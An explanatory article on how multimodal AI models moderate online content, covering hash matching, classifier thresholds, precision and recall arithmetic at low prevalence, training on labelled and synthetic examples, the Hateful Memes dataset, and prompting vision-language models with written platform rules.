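# Content moderation by multimodal AI models: what written rules, value alignment and human-checked labels can and cannot guarantee

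## How automated moderation works and what a guarantee would mean

Content moderation is the work of finding posts that break an online platform's rules and deciding whether to remove them, put a warning over them, suspend the account, or leave them alone. Users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). No workforce could look at all of it, so software sorts it first. The software has to apply the platform's written rules, which state what is forbidden, what is allowed and which exceptions hold. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts about 3,000 words of these rules at the social network Bluesky and more than 26,000 at Meta.

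Many posts combine words with a picture or video, so platforms have begun to use multimodal models, which are AI models that process text and images together. The most general of these, vision-language models, answer in text and can follow written instructions. How much we can trust the results depends on where in the system errors arise and how people count them.

### One post through the system

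A platform might forbid the sale of live animals but let registered shelters ask for an adoption fee. If a user posts a photograph of puppies in a basket with the caption "Four left, £150 each, message me", the photograph and caption together offer animals for sale. The post would be harmless if the same photograph had the caption "All healthy at the vet today", or if the same caption appeared under a photograph of garden chairs. A model that processes only pictures and another that processes only captions therefore lack the information to identify the sale. If the platform tuned them to flag such posts anyway, they would also flag ordinary photographs of puppies and advertisements for second-hand chairs.

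The first test, which takes the least computation, is whether a picture matches one that someone has already judged. A hash function turns the file into a short string, called a hash, and the system looks for that string in a database of hashes of judged material. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes the two main types. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so a match almost certainly means that two files are identical. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes. In Ofcom's simplified example, the software turns the picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid and writes 1 or 0 for each square depending on its brightness relative to the average. Two pictures match if their 25-digit strings are close enough, and the platform decides how close that is. The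 method still works when pictures are resized or re-saved, but it produces both false matches and missed ones. It also compares whole images rather than the objects in them, so two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

Platforms share some of these databases. GIFCT (2026), an industry body that works against terrorism online, runs one for terrorist and violent extremist material, and each member decides under its own rules how to act on a match. The post with the puppies matches no entry in any database, so it goes on to the next step.

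The next stage is a classifier, a model that gives each post a label or a score for how likely it is to break a rule. If the score is above a set threshold, the system acts or sends the post to a person. *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Moderation via Policy-Aligned Reasoning and Hierarchical Labeling* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Posts there go through keyword and database matching, then through separate models for each type of risk. Posts that these models cannot settle go to a vision-language model, and what remains goes to human moderators.

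Moderation systems run a light filter before the large model to reduce cost. TikTok receives hundreds of millions of new videos a day, and *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that compares each one with a bank of known risky videos and drops 97.5% of the traffic before the large model runs. The system costs 1.5% of what running the large model on everything would cost. But a violation that the filter drops never reaches the large model. If a filter passes 95% of violations and the model catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5% of all violations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their offline scores don't count the violations the filter missed, because they drew the test videos from those it had let through.

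Suppose the puppies reach the vision-language model, with a prompt that asks whether the post breaks the rule on animal sales. Wang and colleagues turn such a model into a classifier by training it to answer only "Yes" or "No". Before it answers, the model assigns a raw number to each possible word; call these $\ell_Y$ and $\ell_N$. The score is

$$p_Y = \frac{e^{\ell_Y}}{e^{\ell_Y}+e^{\ell_N}}$$

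With $\ell_Y = 2$ and $\ell_N = 0$, the score is 0.88. The platform can set a threshold on this score, but the formula does not ensure that the post has an 88% chance of breaking the rules.

Models tend to moderate more accurately when they can process a post's images as well as its text. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested models on brand safety, which means identifying material that advertisers want to avoid. Multimodal models beat their text-only versions with one exception, though human reviewers were more accurate still. But a model with access to both text and images may still fail to combine them properly. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) gave three vision-language models 60 image pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe member. The models correctly answered a question about what the image showed for 48 to 51 of the pairs, but gave the right safety verdict on both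 members for only 15 to 28. Their scores still ranked a random unsafe input above a random safe one roughly 80% of the time, which suggests that some of the errors came from where the cut-off between safe and unsafe was set. Combinations of images cause similar difficulty. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) combined individually harmless images into harmful sets. Four commercial moderation services caught between 10% and 30% of these sets, while GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 59% to 71%.

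A score of 0.88 might fall in a middle band, too high to ignore and too low for automatic removal. Large platforms commonly sort posts this way, as Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) note in *CoPE*, and send the uncertain ones to people. A reviewer sees an animal sale and removes the post. (Reviewers also have a second job, which Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) keeps apart from deciding cases: they recheck samples of earlier decisions to find out how well the technology works.)

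The user then appeals. She volunteers at a registered shelter, and £150 is its adoption fee. The post was within the rules, but neither the picture nor the caption showed that the £150 was a shelter's adoption fee. Appeals exist partly to bring out such facts, and Meta has kept them while moving more enforcement to AI. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), users can still contest a decision, and people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

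### Counting the errors

Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 posts break the rules, a share called the prevalence. Suppose also that the system catches 90% of those posts and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Permitted posts | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of violating posts that the system flags, here 9,000 of 10,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted posts that it wrongly flags, here 9,900 of 990,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, here 9,000 of 18,900, or about 48%. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the recall and false-positive rate look good. Permitted posts outnumber violating ones 99 to 1, so the 1% of permitted posts that are wrongly flagged outnumber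 the 90% of violating posts that are correctly flagged.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show this. It is 98.9% here, but a useless system that flagged nothing would score 99.0%. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about a moderation system from "99% accurate" without also knowing the prevalence and at least two of the other figures.

With prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $q$, the general relation is

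$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)q}$$

At the same recall and false-positive rate, precision is 99% when half the posts break the rules, 91% when a tenth do, and 8% when one in a thousand does. To reach 90% precision when 1% of posts break the rules, the system would have to cut its false-positive rate about tenfold, to 0.1%, without losing recall.

Real prevalence is low. Majumdar and colleagues had people label 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged 2.7% of them violating. Single types of violation can be much rarer: Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of what people viewed on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. (The two figures differ in kind, because Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) defines the measure by views, so that a violating post counts each time someone sees it.)

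Test sets often contain a much higher share of violations than live traffic. In a consultation on how to test tools that detect terrorist and child abuse material, Ofcom expected that it might include a higher share of harmful items than the tools would process in use, since a test with hardly any violations cannot show whether a tool finds them. Such a test is reasonable for measuring recall, but its precision figure does not carry over to live traffic. In the Bluesky study, Google's Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.88 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of them violating, and 0.55 on random posts. The two sets of posts also differed in difficulty, so the effect of prevalence calculated above may not explain the whole gap.

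Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose a stricter threshold in the worked example cuts recall to 70% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%. The system now wrongly flags 990 posts instead of 9,900, precision rises to 88%, and 3,000 violations stay up instead of 1,000. The better threshold depends on the harm. A platform might accept many false alarms to catch threats of violence, particularly if a person checks each one, but very few to catch rude language. Reviewers who check only flagged posts can correct false alarms, but they don't see the violations the system missed.

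F1 compresses precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and stays low if either part is low. The worked example scores 0.62. A system with the two values exchanged, 90% precision and 48% recall, would also score 0.62, although one system mostly burdens innocent users and the other mostly leaves violations up. Bluesky's own moderation shows how far the parts can diverge: on the random posts it had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, for an F1 of 0.22. Every flag was right and most violations stayed up. (The sample held only about 27 violating posts, so the recall figure is rough.)

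The same mistakes can look large or small depending on the denominator. Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, and that about one in ten of its removals was wrong.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

A guarantee for a moderation system is a stated bound on its error that holds under stated assumptions. The word is used for promises of very different strength.

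The weakest and most attainable is a bound on average error. Write $f(x)$ for the system's verdict on post $x$, $y$ for the reference label, meaning the label that testers treat as correct, and $D$ for the stream of posts. The promise is that

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x)\neq y\,] \le \varepsilon$$

A random sample of labelled posts can support such a bound at a stated level of confidence, provided later posts resemble the sample. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare, so a useful guarantee sets separate limits on missed violations and wrong flags. Even with separate limits, an average can hide a short period with many more errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describe a steady rate of mistakes in late 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

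The shelter volunteer wants correctness for each post, so that $f(x)=y$ for hers whatever the average. No bound on the average guarantees this. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which classifiers of comparable accuracy gave the same post different labels because of seemingly minor choices during development, so two systems could satisfy an identical average bound and still label her puppy post differently. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures*, a legal commentary, argues that a tool which has only the post and perhaps some other data from the platform will always lack context, and that for many offences guilt depends on information from elsewhere. That objection seems right, and a better model would not supply the missing information. A cryptographic match comes closest to certainty about a single item, but it establishes only that two files are the same, not whether the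 listed file belonged in the database or whether this user had a permitted reason to post it.

The most demanding promise is a bound that holds against someone trying to evade. Here one must first say what the evader may do. Let $A(x)$ be the set of allowed alterations of a post, including no alteration at all: crops, new colours, misspellings. The promise then becomes

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\text{some } x' \in A(x) \text{ has } f(x')\neq y\,] \le \varepsilon$$

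where the alterations leave the correct label unchanged. A trick outside $A(x)$ voids the promise. An ordinary average bound gives no such protection, because an evader does not send typical posts; he sends the ones that get through. Suppose a real puppy dealer faces the system with 90% recall and posts ten versions of his advertisement. If each version had an independent 10% chance of escaping, at least one would escape with a probability of 65%. In practice he also learns from each removal.

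Hash matching shows that these guarantees are largely independent. A cryptographic hash identifies exact copies of a file with almost no errors, but it fails if someone changes a single pixel. A perceptual hash can still match an image after it has been resized, but Ofcom warns that attackers can make precise changes to an image to hide harmful material or cause an innocent picture to match.

### What rules, alignment and labels should add

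Written rules define what counts as a violation, but a traditional classifier has no direct access to them. It learns from posts that people have labelled, so changing the rules requires new labels and retraining. Chakrabarti and colleagues want a model that takes the rules as part of its input, so that a platform could change its moderation by rewriting them. The exception for shelters would then apply as soon as someone wrote it down, assuming the model follows it.

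Value alignment has to cover cases that the written rules leave open. For example, a rule against selling animals does not clearly settle whether to allow a post that offers a kitten "free to a good home" and asks for a donation in the last line. Training should bring the model's judgement in such cases close to that of the people the platform has chosen as its standard.

Human-checked labels should provide a check on both of these. In pre-labelling, a model proposes a label and a person confirms or changes it, which gives a platform more examples for training and testing than people could label from scratch. Every measure defined above compares the system's verdicts with reference labels, which are human decisions. Two researchers separately labelled each of the Bluesky posts, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good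 but still leaves disputed posts. The way people label can also change. Late in 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work.

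## Training a classifier on violating and permitted examples

A traditional classifier learns from posts that labellers have judged either to break the rules (violating examples) or to be allowed (permitted examples). Training adjusts the model until its scores match these labels as closely as possible, in the hope that it will also score new posts correctly.

### How a label changes the model

Suppose a labeller marks a dealer's advertisement for puppies as violating. The model gives the post a score $p$ between 0 and 1, and the training program compares that score with the label $y$, which is 1 for a violating example and 0 for a permitted one. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

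$$L = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Only one of the two terms applies to each post. For a violating example the loss is $-\log p$, which is close to 0 when the score $p$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13 if the label is "violating" and 2.12 if it is "permitted".

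The program averages the loss over a small batch of examples. It then calculates how a slight change in each of the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) would affect that average, and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. It repeats this with the next batch, usually going through the whole training set several times. Vision-language models learn in much the same way. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a meme is hateful. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

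Permitted examples often outnumber violating ones, and the model can then lower its average loss by leaning towards "permitted". Hateful Memes, a research dataset of captioned pictures, has 5,481 permitted and 3,019 hateful examples in its training part, according to Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*. A developer who wants both kinds to count equally can multiply the loss on each hateful example by a class weight $w$ of 5,481/3,019, or about 1.8:

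$$L_w = -\left[\,w\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Class weights make the model flag more posts, but they also change what a score means. Take a group of posts that the model can't tell apart, of which a share $\eta$ break the rules. The score that minimises the weighted loss on this group is

$$p = \frac{w\eta}{w\eta + 1 - \eta}$$

If 1% of the posts break the rules, the best score for the classifier to give them is 0.01 without a weight. If violating examples have a weight of 99, the best score is 0.5, even though the posts have not changed.

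### Why near misses set the boundary

The loss also determines which examples have the most influence. Write $z$ for $\ell_Y - \ell_N$, the gap between the model's raw numbers for "Yes" and "No". The unweighted loss then changes with $z$ at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = p - y$$

An example therefore pushes the model in proportion to the gap between its score and its label. A permitted photograph of garden chairs with a score of 0.01 pushes with a strength of 0.01. A permitted post in which an animal shelter asks for a £150 adoption fee might score 0.88, which would make it push 88 times as hard. Once the model handles the garden chairs correctly, thousands more photographs like it will teach it very little.

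Xu and colleagues' results support this. After ordinary training on labels, their model classified 75.6% of the Hateful Memes test set correctly. They then ran it on its own training set, selected the memes it classified with low confidence, and trained it further on only those memes to prefer the correct label to the opposite one. Accuracy rose to 80.4%. Using all the training memes in this stage often made the results worse.

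A training set needs permitted examples that closely resemble violations, such as news footage of a shooting or a post that quotes abuse to condemn it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes the labelling scheme for OpenAI's text moderation model, which includes such cases. Under sexual content, the scheme has a permitted subcategory for medical and sex education material. Under hate, it permits neutral mentions of a group and hateful statements quoted for commentary, and under violence it permits neutral depictions in context.

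Without enough near misses, a model can lower its loss by relying on any feature that happens to separate the two kinds of example. Markov and colleagues found that their model could label the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hate. They traced this to 21 training examples containing the phrase, 17 of which were hateful. A model that used only the phrase would minimise its loss on those 21 by giving each a score of 17/21, or 0.81. (Contradictory labels on near-identical posts also lead to intermediate scores.) One of the four permitted examples was a warning that threatening to kill all immigrants would lead to jail. The model has to use the other words in that sentence to score it correctly, and four permitted examples do little to train it to do so.

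A classifier can learn similar shortcuts from pictures. Sharma and Patil (2026) warn in *MemeTAG* that background symbols, clothing and dialect can become proxies for harm, which leads to false alarms about particular groups.

Markov and colleagues also tested which words their model relied on. They deleted words from training texts one at a time for as long as the score stayed at 0.8 or above, which shortened the average text from 722 characters to 16. They estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, and took this as a sign that the model had mostly learned the right features. The result is reassuring for direct abuse but less so for quoted abuse, which contains the same fragments.

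### Hateful Memes

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, built near misses systematically. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a minimal change to the picture or caption that would make it permitted. The paper illustrates the method with a mild insult, the caption "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. The meme becomes harmless if roses replace the skunk, or if the skunk stays and the caption becomes a remark about how skunks smell. The hateful memes in the dataset itself attack people for characteristics such as religion or disability.

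As with the puppy advertisement, any classifier that processes only pictures or only captions fails on these swaps, because it must give a hateful meme the same score as one of its harmless versions. Half of the test memes are hateful and another 40% are such swaps, so four out of five permitted test examples are near misses.

Researchers at Facebook made 10,000 memes by selecting from over a million images posted in public groups and rebuilding the selected memes with licensed stock photographs. Annotators received four hours of training in the definition of hate speech and spent an average of 27 minutes per finished meme. Even so, agreement between them was only moderate, at about 0.68 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Experts settled the cases where annotators strongly disagreed.

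The table compares the accuracy Kiela and colleagues measured in 2020 with the accuracy Xu and colleagues reported in September 2026 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small vision-language model.

| Who or what judged the memes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture-only classifier, 2020 | 52.7% |
| Caption-only classifier, 2020 | 62.8% |
| Best model using both in the original study, 2020 | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B without training on memes, 2026 | 63.4% |
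| The same model trained on labels, 2026 | 75.6% |
| The same model with Xu and colleagues' full method, 2026 | 83.5% |
| Trained human annotators, 2020 | 84.7% |

In the competition that followed, Velioglu and Rose (2020), in *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*, reached 76.5% accuracy on a new test set and placed third out of 3,173 participants. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, reached 82.1%. Their model ranked a random hateful meme above a random permitted one 91% of the time, compared with 75% for the best model Kiela and colleagues tested and 81% for Velioglu and Rose's.

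Part of the recent improvement comes from background knowledge. Many memes make sense only to people who know the event or person they refer to, so Xu and colleagues had AI agents look up these references on Wikipedia and write explanations for the training memes. The model learned first from the explanations, then from the labels, and finally from the low-confidence memes.

General models do reasonably well without such training. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports 71% to 74% for GPT-4.1, and Bhaskar and colleagues report 74% for GPT-5-mini. Xu and colleagues excluded commercial models because safety filters may block answers about very harmful memes, so their comparison doesn't show how well the largest current ones would do.

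The best trained models agree with the reference labels almost as often as people do. A separate group of annotators labelled the test set again and matched the reference labels 84.7% of the time, so a model scoring 85% would do about as well as another trained person. A much higher score might only show that the model had learned the habits of the people who made this dataset.

Researchers still build datasets on the same principle. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) presents 9,895 memes, each with a note on whether the detail that would change its label is in the picture, the text or both.

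### How OpenAI trains its moderation model

Hateful Memes is a research dataset, made slowly and by hand. A company that runs a classifier on live traffic has to find its examples in that traffic, where violations are rare. OpenAI's free moderation model for developers scores text and images in 13 categories of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) outlines how the company trained the model in a loop that combined real data stripped of identifying details, active learning, expert labels and synthetic examples. It refers to Markov and colleagues for the details, but they describe an earlier, text-only model.

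Active learning means using the current model to choose which posts people should label next. Only 0.17% of random samples from OpenAI's traffic were hateful, so 2,000 random samples would contain about three hateful texts. Markov and colleagues instead scored a large random sample with their latest model, then chose some texts at random, some with a high score in a category, and some with a score close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. In a three-round experiment that chose about 2,000 texts from 500,000 each round, this raised the share of hateful texts to 3.1%. About 40% of the chosen texts fell into at least one harmful category, compared with 3.4% of random ones, and training on them improved the model more in every category.

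People then label the chosen texts. OpenAI gave its labellers detailed instructions and revised these in regular sessions on disputed cases. For each category, auditors checked ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model had scored above 0.5, and calculated F1 from those. Simple agreement between labellers and auditors would have revealed little because most texts are harmless. To find remaining mistakes, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and flagged labels that differed from the predictions of the model trained on the other half. If more than 30% of a sample of flagged labels were wrong, people relabelled all the flagged texts.

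The team used synthetic examples to fill the remaining gaps. For self-harm, which was rare and had little public data, GPT-3 wrote the first examples. For hate, the team completed templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with the name of a group to make hateful examples, or with an object such as "black blanket" to make permitted ones. As with the swaps in Hateful Memes, neither the group's name nor the insulting word alone determines the label.

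Adding 69,000 of these synthetic examples raised the model's area under the precision-recall curve for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. This measure summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the proportion of positive examples. OpenAI's 2026 document repeats this result, but the earlier paper also reports that adding another 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised the score to 0.843, more than twice the gain from synthetic data. For graphic violence, the synthetic examples lowered the score from 0.165 to 0.093. In a separate test, adding a large amount of machine-written text without checking its labels made the model worse. Synthetic examples seem most useful for correcting a specific fault, and a poor substitute for labelled posts from the traffic the model will handle.

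That traffic also differs from one service to another. OpenAI's consisted largely of long prompts, and models trained only on public datasets did badly on it. OpenAI's model may in turn do badly on a platform with short posts. On social media text outside its training data, the 2022 model scored 0.65 for hate in tweets and 0.91 for hate on the white supremacist forum Stormfront, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the measure depends on how common hate is in each dataset.

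The current model checks both images and text for self-harm, violence and sexual content, but seven of its 13 categories cover text only, including hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors. If a hateful meme has an innocent caption, the hate category can judge only the caption, like the caption-only classifier of 2020. The scores in the 2026 document, such as 0.790 for hate and 0.875 for violence, are also for text only and date from the model's release in September 2024. They don't show how well the model judges images, even in the categories that accept them.

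### Correcting scores for live traffic

Developers often collect violations deliberately, so their training sets contain a far higher share of them than live traffic does. Suppose half of the training posts break the rules and the scores are accurate for that mix. Among training posts with a score of 0.9, nine break the rules for every one that is permitted. If only 1% of live posts break the rules, there are 99 permitted posts for every violating one, compared with one in the training set. The ratio at this score therefore changes from 9:1 to 9:99, and a live post with this score has a 9/108, or about 8%, chance of breaking the rules.

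In general, let $\pi_t$ be the prevalence in the training set, $\pi$ the prevalence in live traffic, $s$ the model's score and $s'$ the corrected one. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}$$

In this example, the model's score would have to be 0.9989 for a post to have a real 90% chance of being a violation. If the developer also used a class weight $w$, the right-hand side must be divided by $w$. The correction doesn't change the order of the posts, so a platform can still use uncorrected scores to decide which posts people should review first, but it should not read them as probabilities.

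The formula assumes that training data and live traffic differ only in their proportions of violating and permitted posts, so permitted posts in training should resemble those in live traffic. If most of the permitted training examples are near misses, as in Hateful Memes, the correction is too severe, because an ordinary permitted post will seldom score as high as 0.9. Active learning also breaks the assumption, because it selects posts by their content before anyone has labelled them. This selection doesn't change the chance that a particular post breaks the rules, so a model that learned those chances perfectly would need no correction. Real models need something between no correction and the full correction, so it is safer to label a random sample of live posts with scores around 0.9 and count the violations.

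### What the examples teach

Correcting the scores doesn't help with kinds of post that the training set lacks. A model learns from examples how labellers decided on similar posts, and many different rules can fit those decisions. Suppose that every animal for sale in the training posts is a dog or a cat. Each post would get the same label under a rule against selling live animals as under a rule against selling furry pets, so training would produce the same classifier under either rule. Only the first rule prohibits an advertisement for a parrot, and the labels don't indicate which rule to apply.

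What a classifier learns from one set of memes can fail to carry over to others. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Memes in the Wild*, collected memes from Pinterest and found them more varied than those in Hateful Memes. They included screenshots of conversations, and software had to extract their captions from the images, often with errors. Bhaskar and colleagues made 500 new memes using devices such as sarcasm, disguised spelling and counterspeech, and adapted each to ten target groups. A model trained on Hateful Memes had an average F1 over the two classes of 0.74 on that dataset and 0.46 on the new memes. The same model without this training also scored 0.46 on the new memes, so thousands of labelled examples gave it no advantage there. The researchers chose devices that models are known to mishandle, so ordinary posts would probably cause a smaller drop. All the models they tested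 tended to flag counterspeech, which uses the vocabulary of hate to oppose it.

Bhaskar and colleagues used 500 of the new memes to adjust the model's internal signals, and its score on the rest rose to 0.74. They had built those 500 the same way as the test memes, so the result shows that a model can quickly learn a new kind of example. It does not show that the model learned a general rule about hate.

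Mei and colleagues trained a model on Hateful Memes and tested it on HarMeme, a collection of memes about COVID-19 labeled for harm rather than hate. Its accuracy was 60%. Without changing the model, they then used it to find the most similar memes in HarMeme's training set and took a vote among their labels, giving closer matches more weight. Adding these earlier human decisions raised accuracy to 82%.

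## Giving the model the written rules

The written rule "users may not sell live animals" makes it clear that an advertisement for a parrot is banned, whereas labelled examples of dogs and cats do not. If the platform includes that rule in a vision-language model's prompt with each post, nobody has to label a parrot first. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-as-Prompt* that this approach requires the people who write the rules to work more closely with the engineers than before.

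### From rule to verdict

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the prompt $q$ as three pieces of input joined end to end. With $I$ for the task instruction, $R$ for the written rules and $C$ for the content,

$$q = \text{concat}(I, R, C)$$

and the model, with parameters $\theta$, then gives a probability $P_\theta(y=1 \mid q)$ that the post breaks the rules. For the puppy advertisement, $I$ asks for a decision, $R$ contains the ban on animal sales with its exception for registered shelters, and $C$ is the photograph with its caption.

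Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts the photograph into a series of vectors that the model can process alongside them. The rule is part of the input to this network, and no separate component looks it up and applies it. It affects the verdict only by changing how probable each possible answer is. If someone deletes the shelter exception from $R$, the score for a shelter's post should rise, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

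The content can include more than the post. The template in the 2025 paper has fields for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. These could have helped the shelter volunteer if her profile mentioned the shelter, because the model would then have had the fact missing from both picture and caption, which the exception in $R$ makes relevant.

The model returns a label, a probability and its reasoning. The order matters, because a language model produces its answer one token at a time and each token depends on the earlier ones. Reasoning that precedes the label can influence it, whereas an explanation that follows the label can only justify a decision already made. (Even reasoning that comes first may not be the real basis of the decision.)

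### Writing rules for a model

Rules that work for trained moderators may work badly in a prompt. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) draw on their own experiments and their experience running safety teams at OpenAI and Meta. They recommend defining every important term. If a hate speech rule doesn't list the protected groups, a model may leave out gender or include hobbyists. They also found that models tend to put a post into the first category that fits, so common and permitted categories should usually come early.

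Within each category, the rules list the near misses it excludes, then the cases it includes. A rule on animal sales in this style would first exclude adoption fees at registered shelters and advertisements for pet food, then include any request for money in exchange for a live animal of any species. These exclusions serve the same purpose as permitted near misses in a training set.

Willner and Chakrabarti published no measurements with this advice, and they admit that the resulting documents are laborious to maintain and hard for people to read. The documents are also easy to get wrong; Willner and Chakrabarti's own sample rule on hate crimes lists one of its exclusions among the inclusions. Palla and colleagues note that models are sensitive to a prompt's structure and format, so two versions of the same rules can produce different verdicts. A platform may therefore end up with one set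 of rules for its users and another for its model, and someone has to make sure that the two still mean the same thing.

### Two systems from 2024

LlavaGuard, an early model for checking images, took its rules in the prompt. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, divided unsafe images into nine categories and wrote each rule as a list of things that an image "should not" or "can" show. Their example for nudity runs roughly as follows:

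- **Should not:** show visible genitalia, which here include breasts and nipples, or other explicit nudity.
- **Can:** show artistic nudity without visible genitalia, teach about the human body, or give guidance on sexual health.

The rule's form is clear, but an anatomical drawing with visible genitalia falls under both lists, and nothing in the rule determines which one takes precedence.

LlavaGuard returned an assessment ("Review Needed" or "Compliant"), a category and an explanation. General models of the time could not do this reliably from the prompt alone. Llava-1.5, with 13 billion parameters, found 15% of the unsafe images in a test set of 345. Helff and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 3,000 images that people had labelled under these rules, which raised that share to about 92%. Fine-tuning also raised the share of acceptable images sent to review from 2% to 20%. At those rates,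 if 1% of a platform's images broke the rules, fewer than one in twenty of the images the model flagged would actually break them. People had checked the assessments and categories in the training data, but not the explanations, which a model had written.

In *ICM-Assistant*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) put the rules into the training data instead. They broke a rule against "sexy" images into attributes: how much of the body is bare, what the person is doing, and where the camera points. Each combination of values, such as a focus on the lower leg, became a search term for finding images. Human moderators wrote 35 short descriptions to cover the combinations and labelled each combination as a violation or not. Other models expanded these into 75,000 explanations and 246,000 questions with yes-or-no, short-sentence or multiple-choice answers.

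The team did this for two sets of rules for children under 13. The stricter set limited clothing and bare skin, while the other allowed any clothing but prohibited sexual poses. The team trained a separate model for each set, starting from LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy rose from 79% to 99% under the stricter rules and from 68% to 97% under the looser ones. The improvement was smaller on 10,740 user-uploaded advertisements, from 90% to 96%, and labeling every one of those images sexy would have scored 87%. At test time, the team only had to ask the model whether the image was sexy, because the definition was in the model's parameters. A platform that changed its definition would have to relabel the combinations and train another model.

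### A test on Bluesky posts

Current models can follow long rules without special training, and ModerationBench tests how well. Majumdar and colleagues released it in September 2026 with about 4,000 posts from Bluesky, dating from March to December 2025, in four subsets:

| Subset | How the researchers chose the posts | Share that people judged violating |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all posts | 2.7% |
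| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine types of harm | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | The unlabelled posts most similar to moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts by verified organisations such as news outlets and universities | 0% |

Many of these "violating" posts needed a warning label rather than removal, because Bluesky allows adult content if it carries the appropriate label.

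Before labelling the posts, the two researchers ran a trial on 100 posts and agreed on how to treat borderline cases. They still disagreed about 31 of the random posts. They settled 21 of these by discussion and left 10 to a third researcher, who also decided 163 disputed posts in the moderated subset and 120 in the near-moderated one.

The team then varied how much of the rules the prompt contained. The shortest version had only the labels' names and definitions, in 242 words. A second part gave the reasons behind the rules, taken from Bluesky's community guidelines, and a third gave detailed rules about what each label covers and excludes. The researchers divided the three parts into 177 rules. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' instructions, so Claude Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote the detailed rules for images from the documentation of Hive, the company whose image classifier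 Bluesky uses. The results therefore show the value of detailed rules in general, and Bluesky's real ones might do better or worse.

With the full rules in the prompt, the models scored as follows on the random posts:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
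| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Detailed rules helped every model. They roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, mostly because they specified what not to flag. For example, the definition of the "rude" label covers crude language, but the detailed rules permit swearing at a situation or object rather than a person. Adding the reasons behind the rules had a smaller and less consistent effect.

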